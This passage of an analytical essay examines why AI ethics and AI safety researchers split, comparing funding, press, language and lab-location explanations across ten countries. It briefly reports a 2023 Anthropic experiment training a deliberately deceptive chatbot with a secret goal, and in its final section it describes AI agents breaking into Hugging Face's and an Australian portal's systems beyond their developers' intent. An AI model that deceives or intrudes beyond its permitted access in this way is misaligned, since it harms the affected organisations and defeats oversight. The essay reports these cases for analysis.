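American newspapers did cover a two-sided dispute about AI in these years, but much of it was the familiar one between left and right, which overlaps only a little with the split between AI ethics and AI safety. People in the ethics camp would share the left-wing complaints, but few safety researchers would find their own concerns in a story about a "woke" chatbot.

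Both studies also miss much of the press. In the six-country study, the team could retrieve only 17.5% of the relevant articles, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls. Long articles about feuding researchers are more likely to appear in papers that charge for access, so the sample may leave out coverage that could have made the quarrel worse. Even a complete sample would show only which subjects journalists wrote about. To test whether journalists set the two camps against each other, someone would have to count how often articles quote one camp against the other, in English and in at least one other language.

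### What stories about extinction do to readers

Much of the hostility depends on the belief that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three rounds of survey experiments that cast doubt on this belief.

| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
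| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic risks from AI. Another group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing quality would be similar across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Study 3 included all three ratings to check the earlier results.

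As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, although the Study 3 increase was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. If such stories distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

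One result did point towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction (*p* = 0.051). It did not recur in Study 3, where the rating rose by only 0.11. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction.

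However, the participants saw five headlines only once, while the ethics camp complains about months of coverage. They could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a foundation or a legislator has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also leaves open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which researchers compete for.

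A claim about institutions needs its own evidence, though, and is harder to establish than its supporters often suppose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the claim step by step. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did cause the investment, more investment need not mean less attention to harm, since companies worry about scandals that damage their brands. In another version, the talk made technology executives more prominent, and they used their position to resist regulation. The paper grants that executives who lobby for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but someone would still have to show that talk of extinction made them more prominent.

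The ethics camp's grievance seems mistaken about the public and is unproven about institutions, but it can still cause hostility among experts. The press may matter here mainly by changing what the camps believe about each other, rather than what readers fear. A researcher who sees extinction on the front page may reasonably infer that her own subject has lost ground, and she is unlikely to check. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this. None of their participants took part as experts with a stake in the dispute, and no group read a story in which one camp attacked the other.

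### How a quarrel in English could travel

Researchers have studied the claim about the language much less than the one about the press. The language claim holds only if researchers outside the United States and Britain come across the quarrel, understand it, and decide that it concerns them.

Most AI researchers understand English, and there is some evidence that American disputes also spread into other languages. In French posts on X between 2020 and 2022, Timnit Gebru's departure from Google was one of the subjects that set left-wing users and critics of technology apart from conspiracy theorists and the far right. The left-wing users and critics repeated the American account largely unchanged, including the charge that Google had mistreated a woman of colour, but this dispute was with the company rather than with safety researchers.

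Statements signed by famous people spread most easily from English into the foreign press. In 2015, an English-language open letter against autonomous weapons, signed by Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among others, was covered so widely in France that experts' warnings about AI became a subject for the press there for the first time. Replies to such letters may get less attention abroad. In a footnote to its summary of the French research, Orange mentions the 2023 pause letter and the "media hype" around it, but not DAIR's reply. One footnote is very weak evidence, but if translators and foreign correspondents often make the same choice, people who follow AI in French or Japanese will have heard the safety camp's warning but not the ethics camp's angry response, and may not know that the two camps disagree.

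Researchers who read English would have seen both within days. If the language claim is right, there should be a gap inside each country between specialists who know about the quarrel and a wider public that doesn't. That would fit the scattered signs of mild hostility among German academics, who publish and read a great deal in English. A search of German or Czech newspapers could therefore find nothing even if researchers in those countries were at odds.

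English lets people in other countries follow the quarrel, but something else probably has to give them a stake in it. A computer scientist in Utrecht can follow an American feud as she might follow an American election, with strong opinions but without taking part. She has more reason to take part if she wants a job at one of the companies involved, sends papers to the same conferences or hopes for a grant from one of the same donors.

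A survey could separate the two by asking researchers in one country, such as the Netherlands, how much time they spend on English-language social media, which newspapers they read and what they think of the other camp. It would also have to ask where they trained, because the people who read the most English have often worked in California or London and may have picked up the dispute there.

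## Which explanation fits the countries best

Until someone runs such a survey, the best available test is to compare countries that have some of the five supposed causes and lack others. This requires a yes-or-no answer about whether each country has each cause, and several of those answers are debatable.

Funding counts as present in a country if donors close to the safety camp pay for a noticeable amount of work there and other funders pay for ethics work. Location counts if a frontier developer trains its models there; a sales office isn't enough. The rationalist community counts if it has a visible local group, and English counts if it is a main language of the national press. The civil-rights tradition is present only in the United States.

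Each explanation should be tested on the parts of the split it is meant to explain. Funding is meant to explain agendas and networks; location, networks and hostility; the civil-rights tradition, agendas and hostility; and English, mainly hostility. The rationalist community could affect all three parts.

### Why the United States and Britain help so little

The United States has all five causes and all three parts of the split, so every explanation correctly predicts its case. The causes are also hard to separate within the country. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million for safety research, set up in late 2023. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from three general foundations and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who is one of the safety camp's largest donors. If a grant from this fund keeps a researcher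 in the safety camp, that could be attributed to both donors and developers.

Of the proposed causes, Britain lacks only the American civil-rights tradition. British law borrowed from *Griggs*, but British critics of technology did not come out of the American movement. Britain still has separate ethics and safety agendas and open hostility between their supporters, so a country can have both without that tradition of its own. The tradition could still matter indirectly, if Britons picked up the quarrel from Americans.

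### Australia

Australia has an English-language press, a rationalist community and funders for both camps, but no frontier developer of its own. Sixteen Australians answered the 2023 LessWrong survey, about 0.6 per million people, compared with 0.8 in the United States. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications for Tallinn and a few other donors, lists about $1.27 million in grants to recognisably Australian recipients since 2023.

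More than half of that went to Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns on AI safety. In *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, the charity's chief executive, Sadler, pointed to the British institute's work on malicious users and loss of control. He called these national security issues and thought "security" might be a better name than "safety" for an Australian institute too.

The Australian government named its body the AI Safety Institute and gave it a broader task. According to its *About us* page, the institute tests new models, helps regulators respond to "risks and harms", and works on international governance. ABC News (2026) reported that Dr Conroy, the official whose team was setting up the institute, had advised governments on AI ethics and risks, particularly those of autonomous systems.

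People we would expect in the ethics camp seem comfortable with this. Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner who co-directs the UTS Human Technology Institute, said the new body would help protect Australians "from AI systems that cause harm" (UTS Human Technology Institute, 2025). The ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decisions and society, has discussed inequality and concentrated power together with AI agents that nobody can yet control. It also notes that the safety institute is working with the Gradient Institute, a non-profit that began with the ethics of automated decisions, on the risks of interacting agents.

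The camps can mix, as one grant shows. In 2024 Tallinn, a safety donor, gave $480,000 to a laboratory at the Australian National University led by the philosopher Seth Lazar. Lazar is a critic of the safety camp's narrowness, and a year earlier he and Alondra Nelson had asked in a *Science* editorial on whose terms people would pursue AI safety. Neither side appears to have complained about the grant.

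Most of this evidence comes from press releases and official pages, and organisations that hope to influence a new institute have good reason to be polite. Australians who attack Californians online also add to the American quarrel without leaving a trace in Australian sources. The community is also small, so its members may be unable to avoid each other. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. The poll did not cover the whole field, but Anthropic alone supplied nearly four times as many signatures to the staff letter of July 2026.

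### Ireland

Ireland should be the cleanest test of whether the English-language press caused the split, because the press is the only one of the five proposed causes that Ireland clearly has. Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Dublin, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, but all four develop their leading models elsewhere. None of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants went to a recognisably Irish recipient.

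Dublin has critics of present harms. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has fought the advertising industry's use of personal data, and Abeba Birhane, known for finding racist and pornographic material in AI training data, leads a laboratory at Trinity College. The AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh earned his doctorate at Trinity but made his career at Oxford and Cambridge.

It is not known whether Irish researchers have divided. If other Irish safety researchers also left the country, only one camp may remain there, and a lack of quarrels would not be evidence for or against the influence of newspapers. A bitter quarrel would be far more informative, since neither donors nor a frontier developer could easily explain it.

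### Estonia, where the donor lives

Jaan Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. He reports giving away $51 million in 2024 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* reports that he has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

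Hardly any of that money went to Estonia. Only one recipient on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is recognisably Estonian, a 2026 conference on a branch of mathematics called applied category theory. Tallinn gave it $4,000, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, gave $26,000. In 2024 Tallinn gave $4 million to Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, a thousand times his grant to the conference. (The list doesn't state recipients' countries, and Tallinn may have made other donations at home.)

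Estonia therefore helps distinguish two versions of the funding explanation. In the first, a rich donor might influence the people around him through friendship and example, so Estonia should have a strong safety camp and perhaps a split. In the second, money might work by paying for jobs and conferences, so only the countries that receive it should split. The funding explanation depends on the second version.

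The known facts about Estonian research fit that version. University of Tartu's *Estonian Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence (EXAI)* describes a centre that the government is supporting with €7 million over seven years. University of Tartu's *A nationwide network for the development of AI ethics has been established* lists "safety barriers and reliability" among its subjects, along with privacy and security. The ethics network started within this centre, and the philosopher who heads the university's ethics centre also chairs the AI centre's ethics council. Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) says it has planned another centre, whose three themes are correctness, security and ethical deployment. In each case, one public programme covers both ethics and reliability.

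Estonia isn't short of people who might join a safety camp, though. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 1.9% of respondents lived in Estonia and 3.9% in Australia, which has about twenty times as many people. In a forum discussion, *Number of EAs per capita by country*, Estonian organisers attributed a similar 2022 result to luck and a few energetic people early on. One participant thought Jaan Tallinn's long-standing interest had helped. Another knew of no significant funding from him for community building in the country. If so, such a community can grow without large local grants.

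The figures make Estonia look more unusual than it is. The 2022 data left out countries with fewer than 25 respondents. That threshold is about 18 respondents per million people for Estonia and only 0.3 for Germany, so a small country appears only if it has unusually many respondents for its population. Estonia may also have too few specialists for two camps to form, whatever its donors do.

The fund's list raises a further problem for the funding explanation, which assumes two separate sets of donors, because it includes grants to the ethics camp. Between 2019 and 2024, Survival and Flourishing Fund grants worth $153,000 went to FAccT and AIES, the camp's two main conferences. Tallinn also gave $1 million to the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging service and whose president, Meredith Whittaker, co-founded AI Now. These sums are small compared with his support for safety.

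### Ten countries compared

In the table, F stands for funding, L for location, R for the rationalist community, C for the civil-rights tradition and E for English. The last three columns each cover one part of the split. For each country, they list the explanations that predict that part, followed by what is observed.

| Country | Causes present | Separate agendas | Separate networks | Open hostility |
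|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | F, L, R, C, E | F, R, C; observed, with shared topics | F, L, R; two clusters with a large overlap | L, R, C, E; observed |
| Britain | F, L, R, E | F, R; observed, with shared topics | F, L, R; probably two clusters | L, R, E; observed |
| Canada | F, R, E | F, R; both agendas present | F, R; some links, extent unknown | R, E; unknown |
| Australia | F, R, E | F, R; both present, joined in official work | F, R; some links, extent unknown | R, E; none visible |
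| Germany | F, R | F, R; safety agenda probably smaller | F, R; unknown | R; mild |
| France | F, R | F, R; both present, some people combine them | F, R; some links, extent unknown | R; unknown |
| Estonia | R | R; joined in public research | R; unknown | R; unknown |
| Ireland | E | None; unknown | None; unknown | E; unknown |
| India | E | None; joined in official work | None; unknown | E; unknown |
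| China | L | None; partly joined | L; contact among leading figures | L; none visible, but the state limits dispute |

Some of the coding is generous. Germany counts as having safety donors because of a few small grants, and Estonia counts as having a rationalist community because it has many effective altruists.

Several pairs of countries differ in only one of the possible causes. The United States and Britain differ in the civil-rights tradition, Britain and Australia in laboratory location, Australia and Germany in language, and Germany and Estonia in funding. No pair differs only in the rationalist community, so this comparison can't isolate its effect.

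Britain and Australia are the most useful pair to compare. Both have the donors, the community and the newspapers, but only Britain has a frontier developer and visible hostility between the two fields, as the location explanation predicts. However, Britain also has more than twice as many people, and its safety institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were well known before most Australians had heard of AI safety. These differences could also help explain the hostility.

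### Thirty-two combinations and ten countries

Five yes-or-no causes can combine in 2⁵, or 32, ways. The ten countries in the table fill only seven of these combinations, because Canada has the same causes as Australia, Germany the same as France, and Ireland the same as India. No country in the table has any of the other 25. If causes can interact in any way, each of those 25 could go with a split or without one, so more than 33 million (2²⁵) rules give the same results for all ten countries and differ only for countries outside the table.

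Simpler rules reduce the number but don't remove the problem. Suppose hostility appears exactly where every cause on some list is present. The five causes make 31 possible lists, and the United States fits all of them. Britain rules out the 16 that include the civil-rights tradition, because it has hostility without that tradition. If Australia really has no quarrel, it rules out the seven lists made up only of causes it has.

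Eight possible combinations of causes remain, and all of them include laboratory location. Location may be enough alone, or it may also need one or more of funding, the rationalist community and English. We can't tell which from the ten countries, because the evidence about hostility between AI ethics and AI safety is clear enough to use in only three of them.

The result also depends heavily on Australia, where the evidence is weakest. The next table shows how often each explanation is right about hostility in the United States, Britain and Australia, first with the countries as coded and then as if a bitter quarrel had been found in Australia.

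| Explanation | Australia without a quarrel | Australia with a quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Rationalist community | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| English | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Civil-rights tradition | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Recoding one country drops the location explanation from first place to third. If China's silence counted as a real absence of hostility, and Australia's coding stayed the same, each of the four explanations would fit three of the four countries.

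France is doubtful in another way, because Mistral could be called a frontier developer. Counting it as one wouldn't change the scores, since nobody knows how hostile French researchers are to each other, but it would make France a much more useful test. France would then have donors, a developer and a rationalist community without being English-speaking. If French researchers turned out to quarrel, the four remaining lists that include English would be wrong, and if they didn't, the four without English would be wrong.

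### Two strong camps in frequent contact

Perhaps no single cause is enough, and hostility needs both two strong camps and frequent contact between them. Donors, the rationalist community and the civil-rights tradition would strengthen the camps, while developers, a shared language and newspapers would bring them into contact. This explanation fits the United States and Britain. It would also explain why there is no known quarrel in the Netherlands, which has forceful critics of algorithms but young safety groups.

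"Contact" here must mean competing for the same reporters, officials and jobs, because the camps seldom write papers together. The explanation is therefore about hostility between the camps, and it doesn't explain why their networks are separate.

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact can have the opposite effect, reducing prejudice when groups meet as equals, cooperate towards a common goal and have the support of the authorities. If he was right, the kind of contact matters more than the amount. A government institute that employs people from both camps comes fairly close to meeting Allport's conditions, unlike an exchange of insults in the newspapers.

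The combined explanation would be weaker if two strong camps competed constantly and stayed friendly, or if the camps quarrelled bitterly in a country where one of them barely existed. It would also be weaker if hostility fell while both camps remained strong and in contact, which may already have happened in the United States. If Jasmine Sun is right, distrust fell there in 2026, when neither camp had obviously shrunk.

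A defender could answer that the camps had begun to cooperate against the companies, or that Australia's camps are too small to count as strong. Either answer may be true, but if defenders can redefine "strong" and "frequent" after seeing the result, they can make the explanation fit any country. A fair test would define both terms in advance, for example as a minimum number of full-time researchers in each camp and a minimum number of news articles a year that quote both camps.

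### A ranking for each part of the split

| Part | Ranking | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agendas | Funding and the rationalist community about level, then the civil-rights tradition | Low |
| Separate networks | Funding, location and the rationalist community tied | Very low |
| Open hostility | Location, then the rationalist community and English about level, then the civil-rights tradition | Low |

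Five countries have research agendas clear enough to test the explanations: the United States, Britain, China, India and Estonia. The funding explanation fits all five, while the rationalist-community and civil-rights explanations fit four each. Funding's lead depends on how Estonia is classified. The funding explanation would fit only four countries if funding were counted by the donor's home rather than the grants' destination. The rationalist-community explanation would fit all five if Estonia's effective altruists did not count as a rationalist community. The evidence for India and Estonia comes from official programmes, which may not reflect what individual researchers choose to study.

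The civil-rights tradition ranks last as an explanation for both the camps' agendas and their hostility because it does not fit Britain, where the evidence is better than in Estonia or Australia. The ranking is about why two camps exist at all, so the tradition can still explain much of what the American ethics camp studies.

Only the United States and Britain have usable outcomes for networks, and the explanations based on funding, location and the rationalist community each fit both countries. Funding has the most direct mechanism, but the country comparison doesn't favour it over the other two.

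Co-authorship counts by country would help in the larger countries, but Roytburg and Miller's study suggests they would be less reliable in small ones. The study had to drop authors with only one paper, which left 22% of the total. The same rule would leave about 30 people in a country with 139 authors. Removing the study's 400 best-connected authors also raised the share of ties within camps from 83.1% to 90.7%. In Estonia, the result might change as much if one well-connected philosopher retired.

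## Whether the causes can be told apart

Comparing countries leaves several explanations possible, because countries differ in so many ways. Dates are another kind of evidence, because a cause has to come before its effect. Sudden changes can also help, as when a donor's bankruptcy shows what depended on the donor's money.

### From an email list to an open quarrel

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 1995 | Future members of the safety camp meet on the Extropians' email list |
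| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds his institute, at first to hasten advanced AI |
| 2005 | A gift from the technology entrepreneur James Martin pays for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2006 and 2009 | *Overcoming Bias* begins, followed by LessWrong |
| 2010 | DeepMind starts in London |
| 2014 | American civil-rights groups publish their principles on big data; computer scientists hold the first workshop on fairness in machine learning |
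| January 2015 | Musk gives $10 million for safety research |
| December 2015 | OpenAI launches |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy begins its programme on AI risk; ProPublica examines COMPAS |
| 2018 | The two main ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, meet for the first time |
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru leaves Google |
| 2021 | Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic |
| March 2023 | The pause letter appears, and DAIR replies |

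The fear of losing control of AI is older than the developers and Open Philanthropy's grants, so the developers and the grants can explain only how the safety camp grew. The split could not begin until the ethics camp took shape in the mid-2010s. Between early 2014 and the end of 2016, civil-rights groups turned their attention to big data, Musk made his gift, OpenAI launched and Open Philanthropy began its programme. Because these possible causes arrived almost together, their order can't show which of them divided the camps.

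The first attacks on AI safety came before effective altruism's large grants, so those grants were not necessary to provoke them. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, who later co-founded AI Now, wrote in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligent machines was a distraction from the discrimination already built into software. Stuart Russell's centre opened at Berkeley about two months later, with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy. But Musk had made his gift seventeen months before Crawford's article, and newspapers had widely reported his warnings, so the gift, the coverage or both could have provoked it.

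Americans had civil-rights law and English-language newspapers for decades before anyone quarrelled about AI, so these two causes can't by themselves explain when the quarrel began. Both may have shaped it, but something newer must have started it. Gebru's departure from Google and the founding of Anthropic came after it had started, so they can only have made it worse.

The early history of the Oxford institute also complicates the claim that the rationalist community came before the money. Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute's staff helped to found *Overcoming Bias*, the blog from which LessWrong grew. So a rich donor's gift to the institute came before the community, though the donor, Martin, was not an effective altruist and did not pay specifically for work on AI.

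Money affected what the institute studied in its first years. The European Union paid for a project on improving human cognition, and an insurance company's support required the staff to research insurance. The institute moved towards AI in the early 2010s, when a chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on catastrophic risks outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. Ough calls Musk's later donation the first major funding for AI safety. In this case, unrestricted money gave researchers time to choose a subject, and the money for that subject came afterwards.

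### How the causes produce one another

Bostrom's book helped to create both donors and developers. Ough recounts that Musk praised it publicly before donating to the institute, and that Altman wrote that it was the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Rationalist ideas also remained part of daily life at the companies. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment at Anthropic in which Evan Hubinger planned to train a deceptive version of the company's chatbot, Claude. Its secret goal would be to say "paperclip" as often as possible, an in-joke about the paperclip maximiser.

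The companies' staff have since become donors themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, then an estimated $3.7 billion each, for a total of about $21 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the pledges at $112 billion by November, when the company's shares began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches its employees' gifts of shares.

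Some of this money may never arrive, because the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Not all of the money will go to AI safety, and much of it may pay for malaria nets, animal welfare or political campaigns. Dario Amodei's stated reason for giving would appeal to many in the ethics camp, since he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

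Still, safety organisations have good reason to expect a share. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival companies combined. Holden Karnofsky, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, has written that many of its employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might review Anthropic's safety claims.

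A non-profit that depends on donations from a company's staff may hesitate to say that the company is dangerous. METR, which evaluates advanced models, says it doesn't accept money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes it from large AI companies. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. The new wealth could therefore divide the safety camp itself, if donors fund researchers who help the developers but not campaigners who want to stop them.

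Donors also fund some of the journalism through which the camps learn about each other. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, as the publication discloses, and Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received money from other donors close to effective altruism. (Tarbell says it doesn't accept donations from the companies that build frontier AI or, at present, from their employees.) Other donors have funded journalism about AI's present harms. The Markup, a newsroom that investigated algorithms, started with $20 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, and smaller sums from Ford, MacArthur and other foundations.

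A donor can influence coverage by paying a reporter to cover one subject full-time, though this evidence does not show that donors dictate stories. The Associated Press receives foundation money for its coverage of philanthropy, and readers do not usually take that as proof of bias. If articles from these donor-funded newsrooms made the camps more hostile, the press and the donors would both be part of the cause.

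American civil-rights organisations depend on foundations too. The Ford Foundation helped create the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund with a $2.2 million grant in 1968, and has long supported The Leadership Conference's education fund. DAIR opened in 2021 with about $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur and other foundations. So foundations helped build the civil-rights tradition from which the ethics camp took its questions, and later funded research institutes that asked those questions about AI.

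### How a careful comparison can hide a cause

Comparing people with the same funding can hide the rationalist community's influence, even though it seems like a fair way to isolate that influence.

Suppose 100 safety researchers started out on LessWrong and 100 did not. Donors who read the forum give grants to 80 of its members and to 20 of the others. Suppose too that the grant is what keeps safety researchers apart from ethics researchers, because grant-holders move to an office full of other grant-holders. Only 10% of grant-holders ever co-author with an ethics researcher, compared with 40% of those without a grant.

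| | Forum members who write with ethics researchers | Others who write with ethics researchers |
|---|---|---|
| With a grant | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Without a grant | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Everyone | 16 of 100 (16%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Joining the forum more than halves a person's chance of working with the other camp, and it does so by helping people get grants. The grant is therefore a mediator, and controlling for it hides the forum's effect. A researcher who compares members with non-members only among grant-holders, or only among people without grants, finds no difference and may wrongly conclude that the forum doesn't matter.

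The comparison would still show whether the forum separates people in some way other than by getting them grants. In this example the forum does not, but reporting that result as the forum's whole effect would be a mistake.

Controlling for grants can also create an effect that isn't there. Suppose donors give grants both to forum members and to people with well-known supervisors. Grant-holders who never used the forum will then mostly have well-known supervisors, who may introduce them to ethics researchers. Forum members will look isolated by comparison, even if using the forum didn't isolate them.

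If the grants came first and led people to the forum, however, the researcher should control for the grants, because leaving them out would exaggerate the forum's effect. The same data fit both orders, so she has to find out who joined what, and when. No single division into causes and mediators is right for the whole period from 2000 to 2026, because influence in AI safety has gone both ways. Rationalists persuaded donors, who paid for a larger community. Members of that community joined and founded companies, and those companies' staff are now becoming donors.

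### The collapse of FTX in November 2022

One way to separate causes that reinforce each other is to find an event that suddenly changed one of them for reasons unconnected to the split. The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX seems promising. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was a leading backer of effective altruism, and his Future Fund gave AI safety perhaps $30 million between February and August 2022. Open Philanthropy gave the field about $73 million that year. When FTX failed in November, the fund closed and many recipients faced having to return their money.

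If donors keep the networks apart, people who lost FTX grants should have had to look for work elsewhere. Some would have gone to universities or to companies with ethics teams, and their later papers should have had more co-authors from the ethics camp and covered a broader range of topics. The funding explanation gives little basis for predicting hostility, though competition for the remaining money might have become fiercer.

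The camps' vocabularies grew more alike in these years, and the hostility became much worse, with its best-known peak four months after the bankruptcy. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the networks before and after the bankruptcy. Roytburg and Miller used papers from 2020 to 2025 but measured the ties over the whole period combined.

Even a clear change after November 2022 would be hard to attribute to FTX's collapse. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and nineteen days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave both camps more attention, more recruits and a new subject. Prosecutors also charged a famous effective altruist with fraud, which gave the movement's critics a new reason to distrust it. Hostility could therefore rise because of the scandal even if the loss of grants had no effect.

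A narrower comparison, between researchers funded by the Future Fund and those funded by Open Philanthropy, would avoid part of the problem. Both funders published their grants. Both groups of researchers lived through the release of ChatGPT and the scandal, but mainly the Future Fund's grantees lost their funder. If they began to write with ethics researchers more often than Open Philanthropy's grantees did, the loss of funding would be the most likely reason. If other donors quickly replaced the lost grants, the comparison would show little, so the study would also have to find out who stayed unfunded.

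### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, but not because of its donors. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, stopped it from hiring and raising money. According to the institute's farewell statement, it faced growing "administrative headwinds", and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The case therefore separates the donors' wishes from the university's.

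If the funding explanation is right, closing one institute should change little, provided donors who care about the same problems can pay the same people elsewhere. If the university had held the group together, its members should have stopped working together after the closure, and perhaps moved into other fields.

The agenda survived. The farewell statement says that AI companies, government agencies, non-profits and academic centres now work on the institute's subjects. Ough also reports that Toby Ord and Eric Drexler continued to work on AI governance, Ord at another Oxford institute, and that Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safe AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI had already become a separate organisation. None of the people whose later work Ough describes moved to the ethics camp.

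This fits the community explanation about as well as the funding explanation. In its last years the institute shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar non-profits, and its staff would have kept their friends and interests without any donor's help. Nobody appears to have counted how often they co-wrote papers with ethics researchers before and after 2024.

People had also been leaving the institute for years before it closed, and by June 2022 its staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. Comparing 2023 with 2025 would therefore miss most of the change. The 2020 freeze is a better starting date, though it coincided with the pandemic.

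The history shows that money was not always enough. When Jan Kulveit wanted to extend his forecasts of Covid's spread to the whole world, a donor offered to pay, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept and the project never grew. The institute later asked Open Philanthropy to plead with the head of the university for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the appeal was badly received. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, thought the faculty's philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre with similar interests, was still open in the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024.

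The closure is weak evidence of hostility between the camps. Émile Torres, a critic of the safety camp, found Bostrom's racist 1996 email, and the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. But it cleared him in August 2023 and told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The staff's main dispute was with their own faculty over hiring, paperwork and money, and it began years before the email came to light.

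### New foundation money since 2025

In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. These subjects are much closer to the ethics camp's agenda than to the safety camp's. That month OpenAI's foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company, promised $25 billion for medical research and for making society more resilient to AI.

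Coefficient Giving was increasing its spending on safety at the same time, so both camps had more money, from separate donors. The funding explanation therefore predicts fairly clearly that their networks should move further apart. The ethics camp, previously a loose collection of groups, should also become more tightly connected if its members now apply to one large fund. Agendas should diverge unless the new donors deliberately pay for projects that cover both ethics and safety.

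It is too early to check the networks, because a grant made in early 2026 may pay a doctoral student whose first paper appears in 2027 or 2028. Nobody has published a count of how much of the new money has gone to each camp, or to people who work in both. If Jasmine Sun is right about 2026, hostility has fallen while the money grew, which suggests that something other than the size of the two budgets determines how hostile the camps are.

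Some donors fund work that spans both fields. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, helped to fund Atoosa Kasirzadeh's part in the study of how ethics and safety might cooperate. If many donors did this, more money would bring the camps together. The funding explanation would then need to include what donors ask for as well as how many there are.

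### When agents entered other people's systems

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and another incident that year involved an Australian government portal. These incidents don't fit the usual division between AI ethics and AI safety. The breaches did present harm to real organisations, and they were also a loss of control because the agents had gone beyond what their developers intended.

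Such events need not end the argument about which danger is real, because each camp can describe the same break-in in its own terms and both descriptions can be true. A safety researcher sees a system that pursued a goal by means nobody wanted, and expects worse from a more capable one. An ethics researcher sees a company that ran a hazardous experiment without adequate containment and left strangers to deal with the result.

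The incidents do weaken one argument that some ethics researchers had used. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe papers that reject concern about loss of control because it assumes abilities that the systems in use often lack. That is still a good objection to many products sold as intelligent, but it is much less convincing when applied to agents that have broken into a company's computers. The incidents do not affect a different argument, that talk of extinction hides the harm AI already does, because a break-in is not an extinction and the earlier harms remain.

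The known reactions show that the camps' attitudes to each other changed somewhat and their beliefs changed less. The attack on Hugging Face may have reduced the left's distrust of safety researchers, but Heidy Khlaaf and Timnit Gebru still rejected talk of extinction. The employees of AI companies who pressed for a pause were acting on worries they already had. There is little sign that safety researchers gave discrimination or surveillance higher priority. These are the views of a few prominent people, mostly American, and nobody seems to have surveyed both camps with the same questions before and after the attack.

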